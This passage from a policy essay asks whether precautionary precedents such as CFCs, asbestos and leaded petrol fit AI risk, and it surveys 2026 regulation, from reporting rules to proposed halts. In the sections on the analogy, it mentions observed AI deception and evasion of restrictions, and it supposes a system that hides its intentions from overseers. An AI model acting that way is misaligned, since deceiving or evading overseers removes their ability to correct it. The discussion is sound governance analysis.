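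Resilience also has a gap, because it suits damage that stays limited and that people can repair, and a loss of control over AI may not be like that. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They think such a system is unlikely enough that they would still pursue these proposals, but cautiously and ready to change course.

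They also reject using probabilities for AI risk. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier ones, but nobody has a comparable set of past cases for AI catastrophe, and forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. This is a serious objection to applying the rule p > C/H to expensive measures, but it matters less for cheap ones, whose threshold may be below even the lowest estimate.

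### What each side leaves out

Both sides cite the history of the internet. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines online, and within a day it had compromised 5–10% of them. Bommasani and colleagues blame design choices made when the network served a small group of trusted users. Researchers had warned about such weaknesses years earlier, but the weaknesses were very hard to remove by the time the internet became commercial.

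Kapoor and Narayanan draw the opposite lesson, because people defended themselves with better software and rewards for finding flaws, without restricting access to computers. They concede that government action on security might have reduced the harm. Both accounts are accurate. Early security requirements could have prevented a lot of damage, and early restrictions on who could use the internet would have lost most of its benefits.

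The US restrictions on encryption are a less convincing precedent than they seem, because the concern behind them was not a false alarm. Officials were right to fear that criminals would use encryption to hide their communications. But restricting it involved a risk-risk trade-off and would have made most people less safe. The government eventually relaxed its export controls, and encryption made online banking and shopping possible.

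Advocates of precaution mostly leave out precautions that proved mistaken or too costly, such as the mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976. Critics leave out products such as asbestos and leaded petrol, which governments allowed for decades after credible warnings. They also tend to overlook how often restricting one use of a product, such as CFCs in spray cans, cost very little.

Bommasani and colleagues include seat belts, building codes and pesticides as examples of successful regulation. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, the United States required belts in new cars from 1968, and the car industry survived. But everyone already knew that crashes killed people. These cases show that an industry can prosper under safety rules, and provide little evidence about acting on a harm that nobody has observed.

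### Testing the analogy feature by feature

The hazards of AI differ from one another at least as much as asbestos differs from DES. The comparison below therefore separates misuse, such as hacking, from loss of control where the answer is not the same for both.

| Feature | Older example | AI | Which way it points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before harm appears | Mesothelioma took about 40 years | Most attacks and accidents appear within months | Towards waiting, weakly |
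| Persistence | PCBs hardly break down | Copies of open models can last indefinitely | Towards precaution, strongly for open models |
| Reversibility | Prenatal injuries from thalidomide were permanent | Companies can withdraw closed models, but a loss of control might be permanent | Towards precaution, strongly for loss of control |
| Known mechanism | Laboratories had measured how chlorine destroys ozone | Clear for hacking, incomplete for loss of control | Towards action on hacking, and moderately against costly action on loss of control |
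| Substitutes | Pump sprays replaced CFC aerosols | An older model can stand in for a delayed one, but nothing replaces AI as a whole | Towards short delays and against a halt, strongly |
| Concentration of producers | A few companies made lead additives | A few companies lead, with many others close behind | Both ways, weakly |
| Speed of change | Asbestos stayed much the same for a century | Abilities can change greatly within a year | Towards early preparation, moderately |
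| Size of benefits | Lead improved engines, but alternatives existed | Hundreds of millions of people use AI | Against broad restrictions, strongly |
| Learning from a first failure | Nuclear regulators revised their rules after accidents | Possible for most failures, perhaps not for loss of control | Towards precaution on loss of control, strongly if the premise is right |

Most AI harm appears after a short delay. This is good news, because long delays were the main reason that asbestos studies always described conditions from decades earlier. But it is a weak argument for waiting, because some effects, such as a gradual loss of skills or trust, could take many years to show, and even a quick harm goes unrecorded if nobody is looking. Anthropic took 81 days to tell the Philadelphia police about its model's false tip.

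AI most resembles the older chemicals in its persistence, but only in the case of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers cannot recall these models and that their safeguards are easier to remove. A regulator who finds a problem after release is in a similar position to one who finds PCBs in the Baltic. This is a reason for careful testing before an open release, but not before every release of a closed model, which the company can switch off.

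Loss of control of AI most resembles the CFC problem between 1974 and 1985, when the feared harm was also global, hard to reverse and not yet observed. But Molina and Rowland could rely on reactions already measured in laboratories. AI researchers have observed some of the behaviour that a loss of control would require, including deception and getting around restrictions, but nobody has shown that more capable systems would combine these and defeat every attempt to stop them. CFC aerosols also had cheap substitutes. The 1978 ban is therefore a good precedent for inexpensive precautions against loss of control, but not for halting AI development.

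Having few producers helps a regulator less than it first appears to. Six companies could sign an agreement with the White House, but the histories of PCBs and lead additives suggest that a small group of producers can resist regulation as easily as it can negotiate. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) emphasises that AI involves far more private companies than nuclear weapons or the early internet, which began inside government. When one company holds back, its competitors may fill the gap.

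There is more disagreement about how fast AI will change. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will start improving itself in a loop that greatly increases its abilities. If so, even the 13 years between the first CFC warning and the Montreal Protocol would be too long. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments have decades to respond. Rapid change also makes detailed rules obsolete sooner, so rules with scheduled reviews, like the Montreal Protocol's, would work better than fixed limits.

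The two sides disagree most about whether there will be a chance to learn from a first failure. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) explains that American nuclear regulators updated their rules after Three Mile Island and Fukushima, whereas people worried about AI catastrophe expect no second chance once a system has taken control. One reply is that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable. Both claims can be true, because small failures are useful practice only if the large one would develop in a similar way, and a system that had learned to hide its intentions might give no such practice. This is the best reason to treat loss of control differently from other AI risks, but it rests on an argument about future systems, not on the historical record.

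### What would each measure cost if the warning were false?

Precautions about AI range from filling out a form to a worldwide ban, so it helps to rank them by how much they would waste if the hazard did not exist.

| Measure | Cost if the warning is false | Where it exists or what has proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Staff time and some commercial secrecy | California's SB 53, EU AI Act |
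| Testing and audits | Fees and possibly short delays | White House accord, EU AI Act |
| Conditional limits | Delay or loss of models that fail a test | EU AI Act, FRONTIER Act, SAFE AI Act |
| Licensing | Every advanced model waits for approval | MONITOR Act |
| Halt | The benefits of all more advanced AI while the halt lasts | Proposed treaties |

Cheap measures usually prevent less harm, which the rule has to take into account. If a measure prevents only a share s of the harm, it is worth its cost when p × s × H is greater than C, so the threshold becomes

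p > C/(s × H).

Suppose a hazard would do €1 trillion of damage, and take some invented figures for three measures:

| Measure | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and testing | €0.1 billion | 1% | 1% |
| Conditional limits | €10 billion | 40% | 2.5% |
| Halt | €500 billion | 90% | 56% |

The 56% threshold is for a halt compared with doing nothing. Compared with conditional limits, a halt costs another €490 billion and prevents another 50% of the harm, so the harm would have to be 98% likely to justify it. If the damage were €20 trillion, that threshold would fall to 4.9%. People who disagree about a halt may therefore agree about the evidence so far but differ over how bad the worst outcome would be or whether conditional limits would work.

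**Reporting** has the widest support. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to do this and makes developers report serious safety incidents. Even Kapoor and Narayanan say both sides want transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers.

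**Testing and audits** remain voluntary at the federal level in the United States. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as self-regulation. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has since agreed to form a team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 the companies must have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

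There is no deadline for finishing the audits. This resembles the case of leaded petrol, where a 1926 committee asked for continued investigation and did not get it. Audits also produce useful evidence only if auditors can see and publish unfavourable results.

Conditional limits are a small burden when a model passes. The EU AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document them, and makers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce serious risks. If these measures fail, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the experts' review, dates the start of the Commission's enforcement powers to 2 August 2026. A withdrawal order would have limited effect on an open model that people had already downloaded.

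The Commission has also proposed loosening some of the Act's requirements, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, objects that it "will let loose unsafe AI systems in the EU", according to *The Digital Gorilla* (2026). The change could remove useful protection or needless paperwork, depending on the requirement, so the package as a whole is poor evidence that Europe has abandoned precaution.

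In the United States, the political mood changed in April 2026, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unusual hacking abilities. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that the Trump administration had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI. He considered the Great American AI Act the best federal framework proposed up to July, but opposed it as written because it would override so many state laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

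By 4 December there were three major proposals for frontier AI, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none would override stronger state laws.

- **FRONTIER Act.** The version that members of both parties introduced in July would require audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with more demanding rules for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A revised version from Representative Lori Trahan is the least prescriptive of the three proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards.
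- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of it would take 18 months to start.
- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a company released an advanced model.

Legally, licensing is therefore only a proposal, but Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Commerce Department showed in June that it could force a company to withdraw its models. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an intervention needs more justification if it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A licensing law would still do the first two, but Congress would at least have voted for it, and companies would know the criteria in advance.

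A licensing system must also decide who has to prove what. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that some researchers want AI developers to demonstrate that risks stay below fixed limits, as nuclear operators do. Nuclear engineers can draw on long experience to estimate how often pumps and valves fail, but AI developers have no comparable data on loss of control. A licence that required them to meet a strict numerical limit could therefore amount to a ban.

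A **halt** has the greatest downsides of any measure, and officials rarely discuss it. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports by US states, found that the reports largely left out the option of slowing or refusing AI. Supporters of an international halt to superintelligence accept that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but consider a race to build it more dangerous. They should also count the harm to patients who would have benefited from discoveries that a halt delayed or prevented.

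A halt is reversible in principle, which makes it less drastic than the catastrophe it is meant to prevent, but its supporters would have to specify what evidence would end it. Researchers took 23 years to clear saccharin of a single suspicion, even though they could experiment on the substance itself.
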